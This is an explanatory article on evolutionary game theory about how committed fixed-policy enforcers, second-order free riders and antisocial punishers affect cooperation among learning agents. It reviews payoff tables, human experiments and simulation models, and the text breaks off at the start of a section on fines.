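# Committed enforcer agents among learning AI agents: when fixed-policy punishers sustain cooperation

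## What are committed enforcers, second-order free riders and antisocial punishers?

A committed enforcer is an agent with a fixed policy of cooperating with everyone it meets and penalising everyone who defects, however much this reduces its own payoff. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread and die out in a population, has long called players who never change strategy zealots. They are rare among people, but a programmer can create any number of them. Researchers therefore study what happens when committed enforcers share an environment with learners, which are agents that change their behaviour with experience.

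Second-order free riders cooperate but leave it to others to punish defectors, which lowers the punisher's own payoff. Antisocial punishers defect and give up some of their own payoff to punish cooperators. Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans*, call these two types of player the biggest obstacles to the survival of punishment that supports cooperation.

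### Two games about cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 point so that the other player gains 3, and a defector does nothing. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1), so two self-interested players both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone.

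Dividing every payoff by 2 gives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for the lone defector and −0.5 for the lone cooperator. In general, the lone defector receives 1 + r (the "temptation") and the lone cooperator −r (the "sucker's payoff"). The dilemma strength r equals the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit minus the cost, here 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) treats the same payoffs as the standard form of the game. In this form, a player gains r by defecting, whether the other player cooperates or defects. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain can depend on what the other player does.

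The public goods game extends the problem to groups. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* describes a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each token contributed pays 0.40 to every member, including the contributor. Each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. But if three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 and the contributors earn 24 each.

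### Who pays for punishment?

Experimenters often add a second stage, in which players learn what the others did and may pay a fee (γ) to impose a fine (β) on someone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a public goods experiment with language models as players, in which one token spent on punishment took three from the punished player.

At that price, a contributor in the group of four could spend 5 tokens to take 15 from the free rider, turning its gain of 12 from not contributing (44 instead of 32) into a loss of 3. If one contributor pays the whole 5 and the free rider contributes in the next round, all three original contributors rise from 24 to 32, but only one of them has paid for the punishment. Each would rather that somebody else did the punishing, and if all three wait, nobody does it.

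Punishing is thus also a public good. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes punishment as a collective act with its own free-rider problem, the second-order free-rider problem. This problem can cause punishment by ordinary players to break down.

People who are unwilling to contribute are not necessarily unwilling to punish. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first sorted participants by whether they were willing to match other people's contributions, then had them play a single round with punishment available. Among those who met someone contributing less than they did, 57% of the dispositional free riders punished, against 44% of the conditional cooperators, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So it seems safer to read the strategies below as descriptions of what a player does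 in an encounter than as types of person.

### The four strategies and what they earn

With a punishment stage, the two-player game has four strategies of interest:

- C cooperates and never punishes. This is the second-order free rider.
- D defects and never punishes.
- CP cooperates and punishes defectors. This is the prosocial punisher.
- DP defects and punishes cooperators. This is the antisocial punisher.

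Shen and colleagues leave out defectors who punish other defectors and cooperators who punish other cooperators. Each entry in the table is the row player's payoff when it meets the column player.

| | meets C | meets CP | meets D | meets DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | 1 | −r | −r − β |
| **CP** | 1 | 1 | −r − γ | −r − γ − β |
| **D** | 1 + r | 1 + r − β | 0 | 0 |
| **DP** | 1 + r − γ | 1 + r − β − γ | 0 | 0 |

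Suppose r = 0.5, with the fine of 0.3 and the fee of 0.1 used in the simulations by Shen and colleagues. A defector who meets a prosocial punisher gets 1.5 and loses 0.3, which leaves 1.2. Cooperating would have given it only 1, so with a fine this small, defection is the better choice even when punishment is certain. The punisher gets −0.6, because it loses 0.5 to the defection and 0.1 to the fee. A plain cooperator would have lost only 0.5. The lowest payoff in the table goes to a prosocial punisher who meets an antisocial one. It loses 0.5 to the defection, 0.1 to its own fee and 0.3 to the other player's fine, for a total of −0.9, while the antisocial punisher gets 1.1.

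Comparing whole rows shows the second-order problem. C and CP earn the same against cooperators, but CP earns less against defectors of either kind, by exactly the fee. Punishing therefore never earns more than not punishing, at least within a single encounter.

Antisocial punishment also has free riders, because D never earns less than DP and earns more whenever there is a cooperator to punish. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) studies the consequences in a public goods game with the same four strategies. It is less obvious from the payoffs why anyone would play DP. Szolnoki and Perc point to experiments in which it looks like retaliation for earlier fines and others in which players target cooperators. They also mention theoretical work in which players punish to protect themselves against competitors.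 None of these motives appears in the table, which covers a single anonymous meeting.

### What commitment changes

An ordinary prosocial punisher earns less than the second-order free riders around it, so it may well become one of them if it adjusts its behaviour to its earnings. A committed enforcer is in the same row of the table and earns the same low payoffs, but it keeps punishing regardless. The bots in the model of Shen and colleagues are committed enforcers because they play CP in every encounter and never update. The other players cannot tell them apart from anyone else.

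A committed enforcer punishes defectors under a fixed policy and cannot choose to stop. A language model that decides each round whether to spend tokens on fines is therefore not a committed enforcer, even if it has fined every defector so far. A zealot that always cooperates also has a fixed policy, but it is not an enforcer because it fines nobody.

Commitment solves the second-order problem only for the enforcers, since the learners can still play C, D or DP. The enforcer, or whoever runs it, still loses γ each time it meets a defector.

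### How the other agents learn

Most evolutionary models assume that players copy the successful. A learner compares its payoff with that of another player picked at random and adopts the other's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(π_other − π_own)/κ)),

where π stands for payoff and κ for noise. The inverse, 1/κ, is the imitation strength. Suppose a second-order free rider compares itself with a prosocial punisher who earned 0.1 less. At κ = 0.1 it still switches to punishing 27% of the time. At κ = 0.01 it practically never does, and at κ = 10 the choice is close to a coin toss. How well the rule fits people is open to doubt. Zheng and colleagues cite experimental work in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, and other experiments in which people responded to what others did rather than to what others earned, which they often cannot see anyway.

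Copying the majority requires no information about payoffs. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* distinguishes simple majority-following from conformist transmission, where a learner joins the majority with a probability greater than the majority's share. For example, if 70% of the group behave in one way, a newcomer does so with a probability above 70%. People can learn whether to follow the majority. In experiments with 1,941 participants, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, made the majority a good guide for some people and a bad one for others. On the first trial of a new choice, 92% of those for whom the majority had been a good guide followed it again, compared with 30% of those for whom it had been a bad one.

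A best responder works out what each strategy would earn against the players it currently faces and moves towards the better one, rather than copying another player. In the version Shen and colleagues use to check their results, a player compares its payoff with what one randomly chosen alternative would have earned against the same neighbours, and switches with a probability that depends on the difference. The rule is "myopic" because the player takes its neighbours' present behaviour as given and ignores how they will react. Unlike imitation, it can bring back a strategy that has died out, because it doesn't need anyone to copy.

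Reinforcement learners work from their own experience, by trial and error. In Q-learning, the method Zheng and colleagues discuss most, the agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action a is worth in each situation s, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then tries one at random. After each round it revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − λ) Q(s, a) + λ [payoff + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

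Here λ is the learning rate, δ is the weight on the future, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. If λ = 0.1, δ = 0 and an agent values defection at 1.5, one meeting with an enforcer that reduces its payoff to 1.2 lowers the estimate to 1.47. A single fine therefore changes the agent's estimate only slightly, and the agent learns the payoff from cooperation only by trying it.

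Language model agents can adapt without further training. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, defines in-context learning as adaptation to the history in the prompt while the model's parameters stay fixed. An agent's behavior therefore depends on what history the prompt includes; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, for instance, showed each agent its own last five rounds. It also depends on how far ahead the agent reasons. Kang proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that only predict the next move and respond to it come close to an equilibrium of the single round, which in a prisoner's dilemma without fines is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation in a repeated game, agents must consider how their present move affects later ones.

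An agent that adapts in this way can also be steered by its opponent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models (a family that includes language models) against a wide range of fixed strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The trained agents could work out whom they were facing and shift to a best response within one game. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. An enforcer would need to steer its opponents, but other kinds of agent could exploit the same adaptability.

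### Deterrence and copying

There are two quite separate ways in which an enforcer could move a learner towards cooperation.

Deterrence is the effect of enforcers on the payoff from defecting. If fines are large enough and likely enough, a learner that cares about its payoff does better by cooperating, even if it doesn't imitate anyone. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) distinguish punishment that only leaves free riders poorer from punishment that recruits them into cooperating. To recruit free riders, punishment must reduce their payoff by more than cooperating would on net, since otherwise free riding remains their best choice. In the payoff table, the fine must be greater than r to recruit a learner that is certain to meet an enforcer.

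Copying is the effect enforcers have as examples, which learners may imitate even when doing so does not raise their payoffs. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) gives the usual account for committed cooperators, which is that they make ordinary players more likely to meet a cooperator, and this raises cooperation when people put less weight on material payoffs.

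Deterrence and copying can have completely different effects on a learner surrounded by enforcers. With r still at 0.5 and a fine of 0.3, a best responder keeps defecting, because defection yields 1.2 and cooperation yields 1. A learner that copies the majority becomes a prosocial punisher, so copying can spread punishment as well as cooperation. With a fine of 0.8, defection yields only 0.7, so the best responder cooperates too, but it has no reason to start punishing. If even a few defectors remain in the population, cooperating without punishing (C) yields more than cooperating and punishing (CP). Deterrence on its own will therefore tend to produce second-order free riders, who depend on the enforcers to keep fining.

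The routes also depend on different kinds of learners. Deterrence needs agents that follow their payoffs closely. Close attention to payoffs hinders copying, because an enforcer with defectors to fine earns less than a plain cooperator in the same position, so learners that compare earnings have less reason to copy it. Whether a given enforcer share f (committed enforcers as a fraction of the whole population) can sustain cooperation among second-order free riders and antisocial punishers therefore depends at least as much on how the learners learn as on the fine and the dilemma strength.

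## When does punishment by ordinary players fail to sustain cooperation?

In experiments, people who can fine each other can often sustain cooperation without a committed enforcer. But in other experiments, and in most of the simpler evolutionary models, cooperation stays low or collapses even though players can punish. All the players discussed below can change strategy.

### Experiments in which people could fine each other

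Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known of these experiments in 2002. As Sigmund recounts in *Punish or perish?*, their participants played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment, then six with it. The experimenters formed new groups after every round, so a punisher who taught a free rider to contribute never benefited from it. Without punishment, players first contributed slightly more than half of their money, then less and less. With punishment, they began at close to 60%, and contributions rose quickly to almost 100%.

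The average player usually earned less in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without it, because fees and fines used up the gains from cooperation. Sigmund expects that once nearly everyone contributes, punishment will become rare, the threat of it will be enough to keep people contributing, and cooperation will be profitable.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities, using the four-player game described earlier. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. In the punishment rounds, a player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and players did not learn who had punished them. The table gives mean contributions out of 20 over the ten rounds.

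| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
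| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The increase was at least weakly significant in eleven cities, and the other five had no significant change. Willingness to fine free riders differed only slightly between cities, so it explains little of this variation. Antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied much more. In some cities people hardly ever did this, and in others they fined high contributors as harshly as low ones. Players in cities with more antisocial punishment contributed less when punishment was possible (a rank correlation of −0.90) and gained less from having it (−0.76).

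Herrmann and colleagues compared 273 groups. Among groups that started at the same contribution level, one more point of average punishment for free riders went with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher in later rounds, while one more point of average antisocial punishment went with contributions 2.2 tokens lower. When they allowed for differences between cities, the loss shrank to 1.3 tokens, still more than twice the gain from a point spent on free riders.

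These are correlations, and low contributions may partly cause antisocial punishment. Cities whose players contributed little in the first punishment round, before anyone had been fined, also spent more on antisocial punishment later. But antisocial punishment could also plausibly reduce cooperation by weakening deterrence. Low contributors usually gave more in the round after a fine, but this response was much weaker in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment (−0.87). Deterrence depends on how much more a player loses by defecting than by cooperating. If players fine cooperators as well as free riders, that difference shrinks, and fines give free riders little reason to contribute.

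Some of the antisocial punishment was probably revenge. Across the sixteen cities, people fined high contributors more heavily after being fined themselves in the previous round. They could not know who had fined them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The strategy DP, which always defects and always punishes cooperators, simplifies this behavior, because not all the players who imposed these fines were defectors. For example, someone who contributed 12 tokens and fined someone who contributed 15 also counts as an antisocial punisher.

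### Whether punishing pays

Punishment can raise contributions and still lower earnings, because fines destroy tokens. In Boston, players contributed 8.7 tokens more with punishment than without it, which was worth 5.2 tokens a round to each of them before fines. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, or 1 per member in a group of four, so a Boston group that assigned more than about five points a round would have been worse off than with no punishment. In Athens and Riyadh, contributions fell slightly, and players also lost tokens to fines. According to *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004), fines in such experiments usually bring little or no net gain, partly because people sometimes aim them at the wrong players.

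*Winners don't punish*, by Dreber, Rand and colleagues, looked at what punishers earned. In the experiment, 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in the other. Defecting took 1 unit from the other player and gave it to the defector. In half of the sessions, players could also punish, paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. Adding this option raised cooperation from 21% of decisions to 52% in the low-benefit version and from 43% to 60% in the high-benefit version. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version.

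The people who punished most tended to earn least. In the low-benefit version, the five highest earners never punished, and each additional use of punishment was associated with an average payoff about 0.04 lower per round. High earners typically answered a defection by defecting. If the partner defects again, defecting yields 0 and punishing yields −2. Dreber and colleagues also compared what people did immediately after a partner's defection, and those who tended to punish then also earned less. This makes it less likely that punishers earned less simply because they had met worse partners.

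It is less clear how far this applies to groups. In a pair, a player can withhold cooperation from the one person who defected, so a fine is largely unnecessary. In a group of four, a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider. Fines are therefore more necessary in groups, but a contributor who pays to impose them still earns less than one who does not.

### How second-order free riders let defectors back in

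This difference in earnings matters a great deal if players imitate those who earn more. Sigmund makes the argument in words, and the numbers here come from the earlier payoff table. Suppose the dilemma strength is 0.5, the fine is 0.8 and the fee is 0.1, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and there are no antisocial punishers yet.

1. At first everybody is a prosocial punisher and earns 1 per meeting. A lone defector gets 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so nobody has a reason to copy it.
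2. A player appears who cooperates but does not punish. As long as there are no defectors, it also earns exactly 1. Its strategy can spread or disappear by chance.
3. Now and then someone defects, by mistake or to try it out. If 1% of the population are defectors, a punisher pays the fee in 1% of its meetings and earns 0.001 less than a second-order free rider. The difference is tiny, but it always favours the free rider.
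4. Punishers eventually fall to 60% of the population and second-order free riders make up the rest. A defector can now expect 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.02, slightly more than the 1 that cooperators earn, and defection starts to spread.
5. As defectors become more common, punishers pay the fee more often and fall further behind. The second-order free riders outlast them, but they lose 0.5 to every defector they meet, and in the end only defectors remain, each earning 0.

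Prosocial punishers can defend a population against defectors, but they cannot win it back once defectors have taken over. A lone punisher among defectors earns −0.6 per meeting, while the defectors around it still earn about 0.

The third step is the weak point of the argument, because a difference of 0.001 hardly affects anyone's behaviour. Under the imitation rule described earlier, with κ = 0.1, a punisher who compares itself with a second-order free rider switches with a probability of 50.02% if the gap is 0.0001 and 50.25% if it is 0.001. Almost any other influence on learners could outweigh that. In one model that Sigmund reviews, players copy common strategies as well as successful ones, and punishers also fine cooperators who do not punish. Conformity then protects punishment once most players punish, but it also makes punishment harder to establish when punishers are rare. In another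 model, some players defect only when they learn that the people they are with do not punish. A reputation for punishing then makes up for the payoff lost by punishing, and neither type of free rider can invade, but punishers still cannot become established among defectors.

Players can fine the second-order free riders, but they have to pay for those fines too, and a player who fines only defectors saves that cost. Sigmund points out that adding further levels of punishment doesn't solve the problem. When nearly everyone punishes at every level, there are few offences, so players who skip the highest level are rarely found out and can become more common by chance. The experiments available in 2007, when Sigmund was writing, had also failed to show that people punish in this way.

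Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, show more clearly how much the fee matters to real people. They ran long series of ten-person groups of students and treated each group as a generation. In some series each group left written advice for the next, and in others some members came back to play again. In every round each student could contribute up to 50 cents to a pool that the experimenters doubled and shared out. A lone defector among nine full contributors gained 90 cents, compared with 50 cents for contributing fully. Each punisher took 10 cents from everyone who had contributed less than an amount the punisher chose, so it took four punishers to cancel the 40-cent gain from defecting.

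When the fee for punishing was 1 cent, punishment declined over the first few generations and then recovered in all four series. In the last three generations, an average of 4.2 students out of ten punished, almost exactly the number required. The average was 8.2 when punishing was free, 1.0 when the fee was 2 cents, and 2.6 when it was 5 cents. Students paid the fee whether or not anyone had defected, so second-order free riders saved money in every round.

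The conditions were favourable, however. Students could write messages to the group, and they often urged others to contribute or to punish. Nobody could fine a student who had contributed the full 50 cents, which ruled out most antisocial punishment. Baum and Richerson suspect that the results might differ in societies that are less cooperative to begin with.

### Letting players stay out

In the games so far, everyone has to take part. If players can stay out and take a small, safe income instead, cooperation can recover even after everyone defects. Suppose that contributing costs 1, that the pool triples and is shared equally among those taking part, and that staying out pays 0.5. A group of defectors earns nothing, so its members do better by leaving. Once most players have left, the remaining groups are small enough that a contribution returns more than it costs to the person who made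 it. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to its contributor, and two contributors earn 2 each, so others join. Once a group has more than three members, a contribution returns less than it costs, and defecting becomes profitable again.

The result is a cycle in which defectors replace cooperators, players who stay out replace defectors, and cooperators replace those who stay out. Topaz (2026) reviews this work in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* and notes that experimenters have observed each step in the laboratory by setting up the right starting conditions.

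The cycle also gives punishers a chance to spread. Sigmund credits James Fowler with the idea, and Christoph Hauert and colleagues developed it in 2007 for finite populations. When few people take part, a punisher faces a handful of others rather than a crowd of defectors. Second-order free riders can still spread and let defectors in, but then participation collapses, and cooperation and punishment reappear from the small groups that are left. In these models such breakdowns are rare and short, and punishers dominate most of the time. With compulsory participation, defectors dominate instead. The freedom to leave makes the collapse reversible, although it does not remove second-order free riding.

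In the models, only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished. David Rand and Martin Nowak dropped this restriction in 2011 and let every type of player punish every other type. According to Topaz, most of the antisocial punishers stayed out of the game and fined those who contributed to it. In the example above, two contributors earn 2 each and a player who stays out earns 0.5. If the players outside together take more than 1.5 from each contributor, contributors earn less than they would by staying out, and the small groups from which cooperation used to recover cannot form. Players who threaten such fines also lose little by doing so, since contributors are rare at that point and there is seldom anyone to punish. Rand and colleagues had found in 2010 that antisocial punishment can also prevent cooperation and punishment from evolving together in other settings.

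The remedy of voluntary participation thus depended on an assumption about who may punish whom. It may still work despite antisocial punishment if players can see what kind of punishing institution they are joining, as in a model cited in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021).

Topaz models a related threat, a strategy that leaves defectors alone and penalises those who confront them. In this model of politics, "defenders" of democratic institutions beat "disruptors" when only those two are present, but a "non-punishing public" that dislikes confrontation beats the defenders. If disruptors beat the public, each strategy can beat one of the others and lose to the other, and under a further condition on the payoffs, disruption keeps returning after it has become rare.

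If instead the public and the disruptors can each spread when rare among the other, the two can coexist. All three strategies survive as long as the public's advantage when rare among disruptors is small. The defenders die out if that advantage exceeds a threshold, which is lower than the defenders' own advantage over the disruptors. Punishers that can beat defectors one against one may therefore still die out once somebody else penalises them for it.

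Much of this result depends on Topaz's assumption that defenders lose some payoff even when there is nobody to confront. If they lost payoff only when confronting someone, the loss would disappear along with the disruptors, and the public would have no advantage over the defenders. In simulations of finite populations, a strategy can die out permanently, so disruption keeps returning only if something reintroduces the lost strategies. Topaz also notes that no study has directly tested whether the people who excuse disruptors are the same people who penalise defenders.

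### Paying for punishment in advance

With pool punishment, players pay into a fund before the game, and the fund pays for the fines. Punishers therefore pay even when there is nobody to fine. The fund also exposes second-order free riders, because anyone can check who has paid into it. With individual punishment, nobody can tell who would punish and who would not when every player contributes to the public good. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) refers to a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues in which pool punishment can prevail over individual punishment if it also fines players who do not pay into the fund.

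Perc simulated pool punishment on a square lattice, where players interact with their neighbours, and varied the fine for not paying into the punishment fund. Punishers and second-order free riders contribute the same amount to the public good and receive the same share of it, but punishers pay into the fund while second-order free riders pay a fine. The type that pays less survives. If paying into the fund costs 1 and second-order free riders get half the fine that defectors get, the fine for defectors must exceed 2 for punishers to survive. In the simulations, punishers died out when this fine was 1.99. When it was 2.01, they eliminated the second-order free riders and coexisted with some defectors. If defectors and second-order free riders face the same fine, the threshold is 1.

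The fund also has to cover its costs, and second-order free riders hurt its finances more than defectors did. Under suitable conditions, the fund ran a surplus with up to half of the population defecting. It never ran a surplus while any second-order free riders remained, because at the fine levels that let them survive, they drive out the punishers who pay for the fund.

Perc assumes that an institution can identify everyone who has not paid and take more from them than they would have paid. He also assumes that the fines reach every free rider on the lattice, even where no punisher is nearby, and that they continue when the fund is in deficit, as if it could borrow. The model has no antisocial punishers, so these thresholds do not cover a group of defectors that uses its own fund to fine everyone who cooperates.

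### When neighbours stay the same

Szolnoki and Perc's model includes antisocial punishers but no second-order fines. Players sit on a square lattice, play in overlapping groups of five and imitate neighbours, usually those who earn more. If everyone met everyone, punishment would make little difference. Cooperators would win only if the multiplier of the public goods game exceeded the group size, in which case players would get back more than they put in from their own contributions, even without punishment.

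On the lattice, cooperators can form clusters and benefit from each other's contributions. With a multiplier of 3.8, this lets them survive without any punishment, and antisocial punishers survive only under a narrow range of fines and fees. With a multiplier of 3, the clusters are too weak to keep cooperators alive. When Szolnoki and Perc ran the game with only prosocial and antisocial punishers, cooperation died out whatever the fine and fee.

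Adding defectors who do not punish reversed this result for a wide range of fines and fees. In one simulation on a lattice of 800 by 800 players, with a maximum fine of 0.8 and a maximum fee of 0.36, both types of cooperator nearly disappeared. But one small cluster of prosocial punishers happened to be in an area of non-punishing defectors. It grew, and after 6,000 rounds of updating, prosocial punishers had taken over the whole lattice.

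At the edge of the cluster, prosocial punishers lose to antisocial punishers but beat ordinary defectors, whom they fine without being fined in return. Antisocial punishers who come close to the cluster pay fees to punish its members, and ordinary defectors don't, so ordinary defectors earn more and replace them. Such second-order free riding usually undermines prosocial punishment, but here it undermines antisocial punishment. As a result, a thin layer of ordinary defectors always separates the cluster from the antisocial punishers, and the cluster expands into this layer.

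Players must keep the same neighbours, since the layer cannot form if everyone mixes, and the fee for punishing must be fairly high relative to the fine. If the fee is low, antisocial punishers lose little by punishing, ordinary defectors no longer displace them from the edge, and cooperation suffers. In Baum and Richerson's laboratory groups, by contrast, punishing took hold only when the fee was low, but those students could hardly use their fines against cooperators. A low fee helps whoever wants to punish, so it is good for cooperation only as long as most of the punishment falls on defectors. The population must also be large enough. Szolnoki and Perc warn that on a small lattice the few surviving prosocial punishers can easily die out by chance before a cluster forms.

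Another approach is prior commitment, in which players agree to cooperate before they meet. Salahshour lists it among the mechanisms that allow punishment and cooperation to evolve together in the prisoner's dilemma, citing 2016 work by The Anh Han. The agreement works only if it changes what players expect to happen when they break it. Unlike a committed enforcer, a player who makes such an agreement can still change strategy later.

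### Two punishment pools in a population that mixes freely

Salahshour asked whether prosocial punishment could win without fixed neighbours, voluntary participation or similar help. In the model, groups of nine form at random from a large population and play a public goods game. Cooperators may then contribute to a prosocial punishment pool, and defectors to an antisocial one. Each pool multiplies what it receives and spends part of the result on first-order punishment. The prosocial pool punishes defectors, and the antisocial pool punishes cooperators. Each pool spends the rest on punishing players of its own side who did not contribute to the pool.

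Suppose two cooperators each pay 1 into the prosocial pool, which multiplies the money by 5 and sets aside half of the total to punish cooperators who have not paid. If the group has only one such player, all 5 units set aside can be used to punish someone who saved 1 by not paying. Because the pool has a fixed amount to spend, the fine for each offender is heavy when offenders are rare and shrinks as their number grows. Earlier models of pool punishment let the same payments finance any number of fines.

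When the punishment pools multiplied payments only a little, nobody punished in the long run, and cooperation won only if the public goods multiplier was close to or above the group size of nine. When the pools multiplied payments enough to make punishment effective, punishers took over. Antisocial punishers won if the public goods multiplier was low, and prosocial punishers won if it was higher, even if it was still well below nine.

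Punishment survived only when the pools spent enough on second-order fines, which are fines on players who had not paid into the pool. But it died out if the pools spent almost everything on these fines, because first-order offenders then went nearly unpunished. Very small payments into the pool, which in this model also mean small fines, led to antisocial punishment, and very large ones led to no punishment. Prosocial punishment did best when paying into the pool cost about as much as contributing to the public good. It did better still when the pool returned unspent money to those who had paid, since players then pay less to maintain punishment when there are no offenders.

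Salahshour also ran the model on a lattice, where each player's neighbours are fixed. Prosocial punishers could then beat antisocial ones at a much lower public goods multiplier than in a mixed population. But under most conditions, the pools had to be more effective than in that population before punishment of either kind could evolve.

The mixed population had a less visible advantage because the simulations assigned strategies at random, so about a quarter of the players, or roughly two in every group of nine, were prosocial punishers from the start. An earlier version, *The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020), adds that when the public goods multiplier is below the group size, populations of non-punishing defectors, antisocial punishers and prosocial punishers are all stable, so whichever is established tends to stay. Fining those who do not pay can therefore keep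 prosocial punishers in place and help them win from an even start, but a few arriving in a population of defectors would still die out.

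## How many committed enforcers make cooperation the better choice?

Unlike ordinary prosocial punishers, committed enforcers cannot die out, so whoever runs them can add as many as are needed to sustain cooperation. That number depends heavily on how closely learners follow their payoffs. Zealots who cooperate without punishing are a good case to start with, because they influence learners only by example.

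### Zealots who cooperate but never punish

Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, added such zealots to a large population in which everyone meets everyone. Mutual cooperation pays 1, a lone defector gets T, and all other payoffs are 0. From time to time an ordinary player drops its strategy and takes over somebody else's. It picks its model with a probability proportional to 1 − w + w × payoff, so payoffs hardly matter when w is near 0 and matter a great deal when w is 1. All the ordinary players end up cooperating if

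T ≤ 1 + y/w,

where y is the number of zealots per ordinary player.

With one zealot for every ten ordinary players (y = 0.1) and T = 1.5, all the ordinary players eventually cooperate when w = 0.1, but only 20% do when w = 1. This is because, when nearly everyone already cooperates, a defector earns more than a cooperator, which makes it 1 + w(T − 1) times as likely to be copied. Zealots increase the number of cooperators available to copy by a factor of 1 + y, and they never copy anyone themselves. Cooperation takes over completely when 1 + y is at least 1 + w(T − 1).

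Defection pays better than cooperation however many zealots there are, so all of this cooperation comes from copying. Masuda defends the assumption that people follow payoffs only loosely (a small w) with experiments in which participants failed to imitate the highest earner about 30% of the time, though other results from the same line of research are evidence against very small values of w. The zealots do not have to be perfectly reliable. At w = 0.1, cooperation was nearly complete unless zealots were both scarce and unreliable.

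Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found a much weaker effect with learners who are more sensitive to payoff differences. They simulated 10,000 players using the imitation rule described earlier, with an imitation strength of 10 (κ = 0.1). In the prisoner's dilemma, zealots had little effect on the other players even when they were a large share of the population. In a stag hunt, however, a zealot share of about 15% raised cooperation from almost none to full.

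In both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector yields a lower payoff than defecting. In a stag hunt, however, cooperating with a cooperator yields a higher payoff than defecting, so a player does best by doing what most others do. Once zealots have led enough learners to cooperate, cooperation becomes the better choice for the rest, and each learner that switches strengthens the incentive for the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection remains the better choice however many others cooperate.

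These thresholds depend on how players learn. In the stag hunt, reducing the imitation strength from 10 to 1 lowered the number of zealots needed in a very large population from about 0.4 per ordinary player to about 0.08. In the prisoner's dilemma, it increased cooperation gradually, without a tipping point. Under a rule like Masuda's, however, the prisoner's dilemma does have a threshold. For a dilemma strength of 0.5 and strong selection, Cardillo and Masuda put it at 0.5 zealots per ordinary player, or a third of the whole population.

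The contrast between games is even greater for best responders. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes a coordination game on a network in which 16 committed players converted the others when placed in the most central positions, but only a few others when placed in the least central ones. In a public goods game where contributors get back less from a contribution than they put in, universal defection is the only equilibrium, and no placement of cooperators changes what a best responder gains by defecting.

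In their game with fines, Shen and colleagues also tested bots that cooperate but never punish. These bots increased cooperation in a population that mixes freely and in networks where a few players have very many neighbours. On a square lattice, they reduced cooperation among learners who imitated successful neighbours and had little effect among best responders.

### How fines turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt

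In the payoff table used here, a player gains r by defecting, no matter whom it meets. Adding cooperators raises everyone's payoff but doesn't change that gain, whereas fines can.

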